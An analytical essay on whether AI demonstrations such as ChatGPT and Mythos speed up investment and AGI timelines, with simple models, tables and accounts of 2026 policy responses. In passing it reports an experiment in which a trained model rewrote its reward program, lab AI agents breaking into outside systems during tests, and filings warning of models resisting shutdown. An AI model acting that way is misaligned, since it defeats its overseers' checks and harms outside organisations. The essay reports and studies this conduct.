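Christiano accepted the figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He also corrected his argument about credit, and the correction favoured Habryka. When many independent events affect a total, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If AI investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent events that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A $10 billion effect is therefore more plausible than he had first suggested.

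### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen

They agreed on a rise of 2 to 5 per cent but disagreed about how much sooner it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano guessed one to two weeks, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He put the whole effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT shortened AGI timelines by 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money it attracted was more dangerous than ordinary AI investment because much more of it would go directly towards AGI, and guessed that each dollar counted three to five times as much. He based this on an older guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and thought that extra investment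 would attract still more.

Multiplying $10 billion by three to five gives $30 billion to $50 billion, and multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by the same amount gives three to ten weeks. The multiplier alone accounts for much of the gap between Christiano's estimate and Habryka's. The rest of Habryka's estimate comes from the race and the further investment, neither of which he quantified.

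The multiplier of three to five applies to the $10 billion only if that money is three to five times as useful as the average AI dollar, because the total of $200 billion to $500 billion already includes some money for AGI. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research and the rest goes to applications, which count a tenth as much, the average dollar is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of a dollar of AGI research. About 52 per cent of the $10 billion would then have to go to AGI research for it to be worth three times the average, and about 94 per cent for it to be worth five times. Most of Microsoft's payment to OpenAI might count as AGI research, but Google's planned YouTube tools for swapping the clothes and landscapes in videos would not.

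Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. On 1 February 2023, Reuters had reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison considered a *New York Times* figure much more reliable. Two people with knowledge of the numbers had told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, while Similarweb had estimated 13 million daily visitors. Thirty million users in two months is still a lot, but if Willison was right, Habryka had less reason to raise his estimate.

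### How to turn money into time

Neither of them showed how to get from a percentage to a number of weeks, but a simple model gives an upper limit. Suppose that spending on AI grows at a rate g each year, and that a demonstration raises it by a share x, permanently, so that spending is always 1 + x times what it would have been. Spending then reaches any given level earlier than it would have, and the time saved is the time that ordinary growth would have needed to produce the same rise. If that time is Δ years, then (1 + g)^Δ = 1 + x, and so

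Δ = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If spending grows by 50 per cent a year, a lasting rise of 2 per cent brings spending forward by 0.0198 ÷ 0.405 = 0.049 years, or about 2.5 weeks. A rise of 5 per cent brings it forward by about 6.3 weeks. The table gives the number of weeks for other values.

| Lasting rise in spending | Spending grows 25% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
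| 5% | 11.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| 25% | 52 | 29 | 17 |

The faster spending is already growing, the less a demonstration brings it forward, because it would soon have reached the higher level anyway. A striking result should therefore matter more in a slow year than during a boom.

The model assumes that spending alone drives progress, but AI also depends on ideas, experienced people and experiments that take a fixed time to run, so a 5 per cent rise in spending brings less than 5 per cent more progress. If chip factories are already at full capacity, some of the extra money only raises the price of chips. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is between a third and two-fifths of what the model gives at 50 per cent growth, as one would expect if he thought money explained well under half of progress. He mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people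 among the factors that would affect the answer.

The model also assumes that the rise lasts. Suppose instead that spending is 2 to 5 per cent higher for one year and then returns to its old path, and that progress depends on total spending to date. If spending grows 50 per cent a year, that total is about three times the latest year's spending, so the extra money raises it by 0.7 to 1.7 per cent. This puts progress about one to two weeks ahead at the end of the year. Three years later, when the total has more than tripled, the lead has shrunk to between a quarter and two-thirds of a week, which agrees with Christiano's guess of less than a week.

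Christiano also had a reason to expect that even a lasting rise would partly reverse. He argued that if people keep underestimating AI, spending will jump by more when they realize this, because it will start from a lower level. He was writing about what would have happened if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, and thought this catching up would cancel most of the time gained by avoiding it. The same reasoning applies to a world without ChatGPT, where a later surprise would have been bigger.

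### How long would the wait have been?

The largest disagreement is about when investors would have reacted without ChatGPT. To adapt the model to this question, suppose that GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, would have prompted the same reaction. Suppose also that spending grows at 50 per cent a year before investors react and 100 per cent a year afterwards. Over those 15 weeks, spending rises by about 22 per cent with ChatGPT and about 12 per cent without it. Spending then grows at the same rate in both cases but stays about 9 per cent higher with ChatGPT, which puts it about 6 weeks ahead. If the reaction raises growth to only 70 per cent, the lead is about 3.5 weeks.

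Waking up 15 weeks earlier doesn't bring AGI forward by 15 weeks, because spending would have grown anyway. With a modest boom the result falls within Christiano's range, and with a large one it lies between his range and Habryka's. These figures are upper limits, since they too assume that only spending matters. They are much smaller than Cottier's six months for GPT-3, but Cottier was estimating when two laboratories would build a particular kind of model, which is easier to bring forward than the progress of a whole field.

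The answer depends heavily on the assumption that GPT-4 would have drawn investors' attention 15 weeks later. If investors would have gone on underestimating language models for another year, the same calculation with 100 per cent growth gives nearly 22 weeks, more than Habryka's highest figure. Christiano's account of ChatGPT's success gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4 would have had this effect. He thought people were impressed because ChatGPT was easy to access and made for conversation, so a stronger model offered only to developers might have gone as unnoticed by the public as its predecessors.

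On the other hand, somebody would probably have offered the public a good chatbot before long. OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to the *New York Times* story that Willison summarised, and its success surprised OpenAI. The fear of being upstaged suggests that rivals were close to releasing their own chatbots, although OpenAI may have overestimated how close they were. Pichai's "few months" also suggests a short wait.

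ChatGPT therefore seems mostly to have brought the boom forward. It probably drew investors' attention some months earlier than it would otherwise have come, and brought AGI forward by weeks. OpenAI was already improving its models, Microsoft was already investing out of fear, and Google had a rival product that it was reluctant to release. This conclusion would be wrong if Microsoft had been about to stop investing in 2022, or if no company would have risked releasing a free chatbot for another year or two, but neither seems likely.

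### More competitors

The calculation leaves out the effect of more people entering the field, which Christiano suggested was probably more important. Habryka agreed that this worried him most. He thought that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both companies had staked their future on it. If AGI arrived in the same month either way, the formula would give the same answer whether two companies were developing it without hurry or eight were developing it in fear of each other.

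Google's reaction gives some support to this worry. In 2022 it was holding back a chatbot partly because of toxic answers. After ChatGPT's release, it reassigned staff from Trust and Safety, whose job includes preventing that kind of harm, to help release AI products. Those staff may have worked on making the products safer, so this doesn't prove that the products were less safe. But Google took less time than it otherwise would have.

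More competitors do not necessarily mean faster progress. By December 2025 dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Fortune. When researchers move, they leave gaps at the company they leave, and competing companies may repeat one another's experiments. But competition can also make each company hurry. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini models were gaining ground, as Google had done three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. He told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week.

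Some of these competitors would have appeared anyway. Google already had LaMDA and DeepMind, so ChatGPT probably affected how fast Google released products more than whether it competed. ChatGPT is more likely to have drawn in Elon Musk. Early in 2023 he was looking to start a laboratory to rival OpenAI, which he had helped to found, because he thought ChatGPT was too "woke". Without ChatGPT, he could have had the same complaint about GPT-4 a few months later, but he might have paid it less attention if fewer people had been using it.

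## Can a striking demonstration bring caution instead of investment?

A striking demonstration might persuade a government to regulate AI as well as invest in it. Few officials would write safety rules for a program they think is a toy, so showing them what it can do could lead to inspections and laws. Holden Karnofsky responded to a version of this argument, that hype is useful because it helps society understand what is coming, in an essay on his blog, Cold Takes.

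He replied that hype gives people a skewed picture, because some of the most important risks are hard to understand and take seriously, while people easily grasp that AI is "powerful and scary" and that "people like me" had better be the ones to build it. Someone who draws that lesson becomes both more alarmed and more willing to spend. In the budget example, the demonstration has raised L, the loss from letting a rival succeed alone.

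The months after ChatGPT's release gave some support to both sides. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. Britain was planning a summit on AI safety, and the White House had negotiated voluntary commitments with the leading developers. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, saw this as the wrong kind of caution, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available and so largely spared companies from answering for products they were already selling. He also feared that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push Washington towards harsher limits on China's access to chips, whose benefits might not justify their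 costs.

### Capability and misbehaviour

A demonstration of capability, such as Mythos finding software faults, should impress someone who doubts that AI will become powerful. A demonstration in which a model does something its makers did not want should worry someone who expects powerful AI to behave well. Neither will worry an official who believes that no company would run a dangerous system, or that the government would step in if one did. It is hard to think of a demonstration, short of actual harm, that would change that official's mind.

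Safety researchers usually have to stage misbehaviour because they want to study it before it does damage. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly bad conduct, then gave it access to the program that calculated its reward. Very occasionally the model rewrote the program to give itself a higher score, and it often told the user what it had done. The experiment showed that such behaviour was possible, but a sceptic could fairly object that the researchers had trained the model to cheat, so the result was weak evidence about ordinary models.

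People who worry about AI disagree about how much effort such demonstrations deserve. Supporters point out that officials are not specialists and may learn much from a result that an expert finds obvious. Doubters think that much of the complacency in government is about companies and institutions, which no laboratory experiment can test. Demonstrations may be worthwhile even if they persuade few people, because if governments acted on frightening arguments alone, anyone with such an argument could gain influence, whether or not it was right.

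Karnofsky also expected that companies could respond to AI misbehaviour with illusory "fixes" that would stop the visible behaviour but leave its cause in place. He doubted that society could adapt to risks as they happened, because he expected change to be explosively fast once AI became powerful enough.

Even a company that takes the danger seriously may carry on. Suppose that in the budget example success would also cost the company H dollars in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It should then invest when

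p × (V + L − H) > C

With a 30 per cent chance of success, V and L of $1 billion each and a cost of $100 million, the managers would refuse only if H were more than about $1.67 billion. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else and any catastrophe that a rival would cause anyway. A frightening demonstration therefore restrains a company mainly if it leads customers, courts or governments to raise H, or leads the company's rivals to stop as well.

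### What officials did in 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that laboratories' own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. The break-ins, which nobody had staged to make a point, showed both that the agents were skilled and that their makers could not fully control them.

The American government had begun to respond to the models' abilities before then. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. The order was "seemingly in reaction" to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an article by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm did not say which models, but Anthropic had previewed Mythos two months earlier. If Mythos prompted the order, the same demonstration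 made the American government more careful and helped the South Korean government decide to spend 4.7 trillion won.

The appeals for a slowdown came mostly from inside the industry. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call. Laboratory employees also published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

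Trump rejected an AI slowdown on 14 September, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He saw AI as a contest with China, and his allies called the warnings overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump's view is almost exactly the lesson that Karnofsky expected people to draw. But Trump had opposed AI regulation long before September, so the warnings failed to change his view rather than creating it.

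On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models during training and use, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits and make sure the company acts on them. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and he called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). The controls are meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, as they had in the summer. Karnofsky would probably have asked whether the companies were fixing the cause of the break-ins or only blocking the break-ins. The answer depends on the auditors, and the accord was too new for anyone to judge them.

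When Trump unveiled a voluntary AI safety pact, he also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House chose to convey the technology's promise. Five days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, and gave it 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Within a week, his government had adopted safety measures and promoted faster building. It had already wanted faster building, so the safety measures are more likely to be an effect of the summer's events.

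The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies, which Baker Botts described as part of tougher enforcement after the breaches. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that would keep out competitors.

In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said he opposed any "robust" regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, or any "globalist" regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The second wording would make the remark mainly about international rules. In both versions he rejected anything meant to "control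 and stifle" the technology. Days earlier his Commerce Department had told data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get licences for advanced chips, so that Chinese companies could not use them remotely. An alleged spying scandal involving Nvidia had just strengthened the case for such controls, so the rule is weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations. Together with Trump's remarks, it does show that a government can restrict a rival's use of AI while refusing to restrain its own companies.

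Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think talk of danger can make matters worse. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have used a supposed arms race and speculative "existential" risks to hurry AI into military use, with weaker safety standards than the armed forces apply to other equipment. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr's approach. Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept.

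For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years. That is about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times Starr's limit. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, which Khlaaf and Myers West would call speculative. But a government that believed him and used Starr's standard could not have accepted voluntary promises as enough.

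### What the public wanted

Americans leaned towards caution, though less consistently than the headlines suggested. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be bad. When asked to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

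Two days earlier, CBS News and YouGov had finished questioning 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The results of the two surveys may differ only because the questions did. Someone can want both safety and the lead, and choose safety when forced to pick one. A politician who looks only at the CBS result on China can claim public support for racing.

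In an AP-NORC survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. About 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so he was not following public opinion when he refused to slow down.

It is much harder to show that the demonstrations of 2026 changed anyone's views. In Reuters/Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. If both surveys were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. The August survey also came after the July news, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the September warnings than about that of the break-ins. Many people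 already had more ordinary worries. A Minnesota truck driver told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and CBS had been recording fears about jobs for years.

### What the companies spent

The people who decided on data centres hardly reacted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the four largest buyers' capital spending plans for 2026 at three points in the year. The table gives its figures in billions of dollars.

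| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Between July and October, when the break-ins, the warnings and the accord took place, the midpoint of the range fell by $2.5 billion, about a third of 1 per cent. The whole fall came from Microsoft, which blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four companies spent about $210 billion from July to September, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

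The warnings may still have had an effect. Companies order chips and start buildings long in advance, so a director who changed her mind in September could do little about spending in 2026. Plans for 2027 are a better test, and they pointed upwards. Bank of America estimated that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is a forecast, and spending might have risen even faster without the warnings.

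Investors did become more cautious in the autumn, but about returns. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October, after reporting their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributed the fall to their spending and to Gemini taking traffic from Google's search business. The companies kept to their spending plans despite the loss, so an open letter was unlikely to change them. Amazon repeated its $220 billion spending figure while reporting slower growth in shopping and advertising, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

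Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, so it was not losing business. But a company with commitments of that size needs its sales to keep growing, which makes a slowdown expensive. Its chief executive can be sincere about wanting a slowdown and still have good reason to want his rivals to slow down at the same time.

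### Do warnings advertise?

Critics of Amodei and his colleagues think the warnings themselves help to sell AI. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that alarm and advertising can go together. Investors who pay a trillion dollars for a company want to own the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. A customer may also assume that a program that powerful can handle his email. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio answered that it could serve as one whether or not Coxon intended it. He noted that an open letter in March 2023 had also called for a pause, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed.

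The investment came after the letter, but it also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Microsoft had announced its $10 billion before anyone signed. Nobody seems to have shown that a warning about extinction led an investor to buy AI shares. Anthropic's revenue figures are not enough to settle the question either, because Amodei published his essay less than three weeks before the third quarter ended.

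Anthropic's share-offering documents are weaker evidence for Serazio than they first appear, because companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But shareholders cannot easily sue over a danger that the company disclosed, so a cautious lawyer would have written much the same section for a company with no interest in frightening anyone.

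Some critics object that warnings about AI spread fear. In October Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Warnings could frighten voters and attract investors at once, since investors can profit from a powerful technology and voters mostly cannot. If so, the warnings would work the way Karnofsky said hype does, because the people who control the money would hear mainly that AI is powerful.

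David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that warnings about extinction from AI were not a publicity stunt, according to a record on openparliament.ca. He said people had raised these concerns for decades, since long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but thought most were frightened of what they were building and wanted someone to step in. He thought they were wrong to believe that nobody could stop the race, because governments could do so by controlling the supply of chips.

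Krueger's history shows that companies did not invent the danger to sell products, but it does not explain why a company repeats the warning in the weeks before a share offering. Amodei's answer is that companies used to sell the technology by hiding its risks. He said in September that the industry had deceived people this way for too long (Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic*, in Russian).

Karnofsky suggested asking in such cases whether a company would make the same decision if it only wanted to succeed commercially. Conrad Stosz, a former leader of the US government's centre for AI standards, said that the companies wanted to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves, and were not asking for more oversight by government agencies. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst, thought that a reputation for safety could help large companies win investors and gain an advantage over smaller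 rivals (Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI*, in Vietnamese). A company that only wanted to look careful could have asked for the same audit arrangement. Karnofsky did not think this made such gestures worthless, because companies gain from looking careful only if enough customers, employees and investors care about safety.

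## Can laboratories avoid the effect by holding results back?

Some people objected that Karnofsky's advice about flashy demos came too late. When he gave it in 2023, ChatGPT was already famous and Microsoft had promised OpenAI $10 billion. He replied on Cold Takes that people in the middle of a media cycle forget how quickly everyone moves on. He added that more sensations were to come, because there was still plenty AI could not do, and that investment had "tons of room to go up from here".

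Karnofsky was right that spending on AI would grow. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* made much the same prediction in March 2023, on the grounds that training the best systems still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. By the autumn of 2025, according to CSET, OpenAI had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power while bringing in about $13 billion a year. The four largest buyers planned at least $720 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, though not all of it was for AI. Karnofsky had also thought the public might move on to another story, but it did not.

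This growth reduces the effect of each act of restraint, and it doesn't show that quieter laboratories could have prevented it. Spending at those four companies was 84 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate of growth, a laboratory that prevents a lasting 5 per cent rise in spending delays the field by only about four weeks. The objectors were therefore partly right, even though most of the money had yet to arrive in 2023.

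### The chatbot that Anthropic kept to itself

Former OpenAI employees, some of whom had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and publicly available systems was smaller. Anthropic also said that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. It tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities even when it published no method, a precaution that makes sense only if demonstrations have an effect of their own.

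ChatGPT came out about six months into the delay. To estimate the most that the delay could have achieved, suppose that Anthropic had put Claude on a free website on 1 June 2022 and that investors had reacted as they later did to ChatGPT. They would have reacted 26 weeks earlier. If spending grows at a rate g before investors react and at a faster rate G afterwards, a reaction that comes T weeks early puts spending ahead by

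T × (1 − ln(1 + g) ÷ ln(1 + G)) weeks

With the growth rates assumed for ChatGPT, 50 per cent before the reaction and 100 per cent after it, Anthropic delayed spending by about 11 weeks by holding back Claude. If growth after the reaction is only 70 per cent, the delay is about 6 weeks. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic was little known and might have offered Claude only to software developers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 to little public notice. Holding Claude back for the 14 weeks between ChatGPT's release and Anthropic's statement probably added almost no delay, because investors had already seen a good chatbot.

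A company that holds back can delay the boom only until a rival releases something similar. Suppose that each rival would take 12 months on average, with the same chance of a release in every month. With one rival, the field waits 12 months on average, and with four, it waits three. In 2022, while Anthropic was holding back Claude, Google was also holding back a chatbot for its own reasons, and OpenAI released one first. OpenAI had hurried because it feared that another company would upstage it. If Claude was one of the chatbots it had in mind, Claude helped prompt that release even though Anthropic had kept it from the public.

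Sam Altman thought that a release could discourage competitors. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, he proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison quotes him as saying that this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". In the budget example, a rival that takes most of the customers lowers V, the value of success, and a free model could also lower it for a start-up planning to sell something no better. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT for free two months later, more competitors entered the field. The comparison isn't exact, because people couldn't download ChatGPT and build on it, but it suggests that investors' new belief in chatbots outweighed their fear of competing with a free one.

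### Restraint as a signal

*Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET in October 2023 and written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, recommends that governments judge the intentions of AI developers and other states by looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to keep its word. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start, for example on facilities to test its models, or commit to later expenses, such as letting outsiders keep checking its systems. It can also spend money that it may partly recover, for example on models that are easier to interpret.

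Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay in releasing Claude as a cost that falls due later, because Anthropic gave up revenue it might have earned by releasing early. They thought the company was trying to encourage responsible habits across the industry, and contrasted its patience with the way ChatGPT's release seemed to have pushed rivals to hurry and cut corners.

A delay is a more convincing signal when the company gains less from it. Suppose that waiting costs a company $50 million in lost sales, and that a reputation for caution would bring it $20 million in customers and recruits. A company that cares only about money will release its product at once, so one that waits must care about something else. If the reputation is worth $80 million, both kinds of company will wait, and observers can't tell them apart. Anthropic's loss from holding back Claude in 2022 looks enormous now,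 since Claude might have become what ChatGPT became. But the strength of the signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose, and hardly anyone, including OpenAI, expected a chatbot to be so successful.

Claude's delay also could not signal restraint while it lasted, because Anthropic explained it only in March 2023, after it was over. If Anthropic had announced in mid-2022 that it was holding back a chatbot too good to release, governments and rivals could have seen its restraint, but they would also have learned that such a chatbot existed. It is therefore hard for a company to use restraint both to reassure others and to avoid a demonstration effect.

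*Decoding Intentions* caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner also sat on the non-profit board that controlled the company. After meeting her to discuss the paper, Altman wrote in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism. His complaint is understandable, since few chief executives would like a director to praise a competitor in public. Toner later said that he had also lied to other board members to get her removed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The New Yorker gave a similar account from a source familiar with the events, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

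The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned. The paper was probably not the main cause of the dismissal. Toner said the board was already talking seriously about firing him when the dispute began, after what she described as years of dishonesty. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about her claims.

Toner also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, and in May 2026 she testified that it had found out through social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). Karnofsky had urged companies to practise making hard decisions, such as whether to release a product that might lead to more hype. If Toner is right, the board, which was responsible for OpenAI's mission, had no chance to consider that question before one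 of the industry's most influential releases, though it might have approved the release anyway.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Some people left conversations with Anthropic's leaders believing that the delay was part of a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning the best that any AI system could do at the time. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models as good as any for its safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would catch up only after another company released something better.

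The early releases fitted this description, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the frontier, and later releases have done so routinely. Critics accuse Amodei of breaking a promise, or at least of changing course without saying so. Some employees have replied informally that the company never explicitly committed to not pushing the frontier, and was only describing what it was trying to do at the time.

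The evidence for a promise is mostly people's later recollections of private conversations. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a commitment, or he may have let them believe more than he meant. Anthropic's published position in 2023 was weaker. The company wrote that it must make every effort to prevent safety research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". A company that needs the best models for its research, and needs customers to pay for them, has a strong reason to release them. Still, the two men's impressions agree, and an investor who believed that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier might have valued it partly for that reason.

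In February 2026 Anthropic also gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Analysts at Fudan University describe Anthropic's safety work as a narrative that strengthens its market position. An American company's restraint could slow a race with China only if people there found it convincing, and these analysts did not.

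### A model that was famous before the public could use it

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos Preview very differently from the first Claude. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not release the model to the public and published a 244-page report on its abilities and safety, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Through *Project Glasswing*, it shared the model with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The company said Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. It wanted defenders to repair such flaws before less careful developers had models that could find them.

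Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described Anthropic's decision to withhold the model as the first time since 2019 that a major developer had judged a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 that year, when Amodei worked there.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public to limit hacking, not to avoid a demonstration effect, but the case shows that withholding a product does not prevent one. The day after the announcement, Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called Mythos a consequential breakthrough. A legal columnist went further in an article on the website of the law firm Paul Weiss. The columnist found Anthropic's refusal to release the model more persuasive than anything the model had done, and argued that the arrival of a model too powerful for public release was "itself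 a sufficient reason" to stop calling AI hype.

South Korea's response is stronger evidence because money followed. Its science ministry began discussing a new approach with experts in May, before Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on 9 June (Fortune, 2026). None of the launch partners that Anthropic named was Korean. The officials who later pointed to Mythos seem to have begun reconsidering their plans based on what Anthropic and others had said about it.

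In 2023, Karnofsky doubted that companies reduced the risks he cared about most by stopping people from using models for things like pornography and misleading images. He thought the hype from seeing what a system could do might be more dangerous than the direct harm. By that reasoning, Anthropic may have guarded against the smaller danger when it restricted Mythos but publicised what it could do. However, Karnofsky was not writing about a model that could find thousands of flaws in critical software, and Anthropic could hardly ask companies to repair those flaws without explaining why. Some of the investment that the publicity attracts may also go to defence. Willison thought the large number of flaws about to be discovered might warrant a huge investment in dealing with them.

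### What Anthropic gained

Withholding Mythos was also a weak signal of Anthropic's motives, because it may have cost the company little. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity start-up, said he shared the company's concerns about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. But free use costs a supplier less than its list price, and it introduces large companies to a product they may later pay for, at roughly five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model. Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, called the programme a responsible safety initiative and also "pretty great brand-building". This looks closer to the case in the $50 million delay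 example where a cautious company and a greedy one would both wait.

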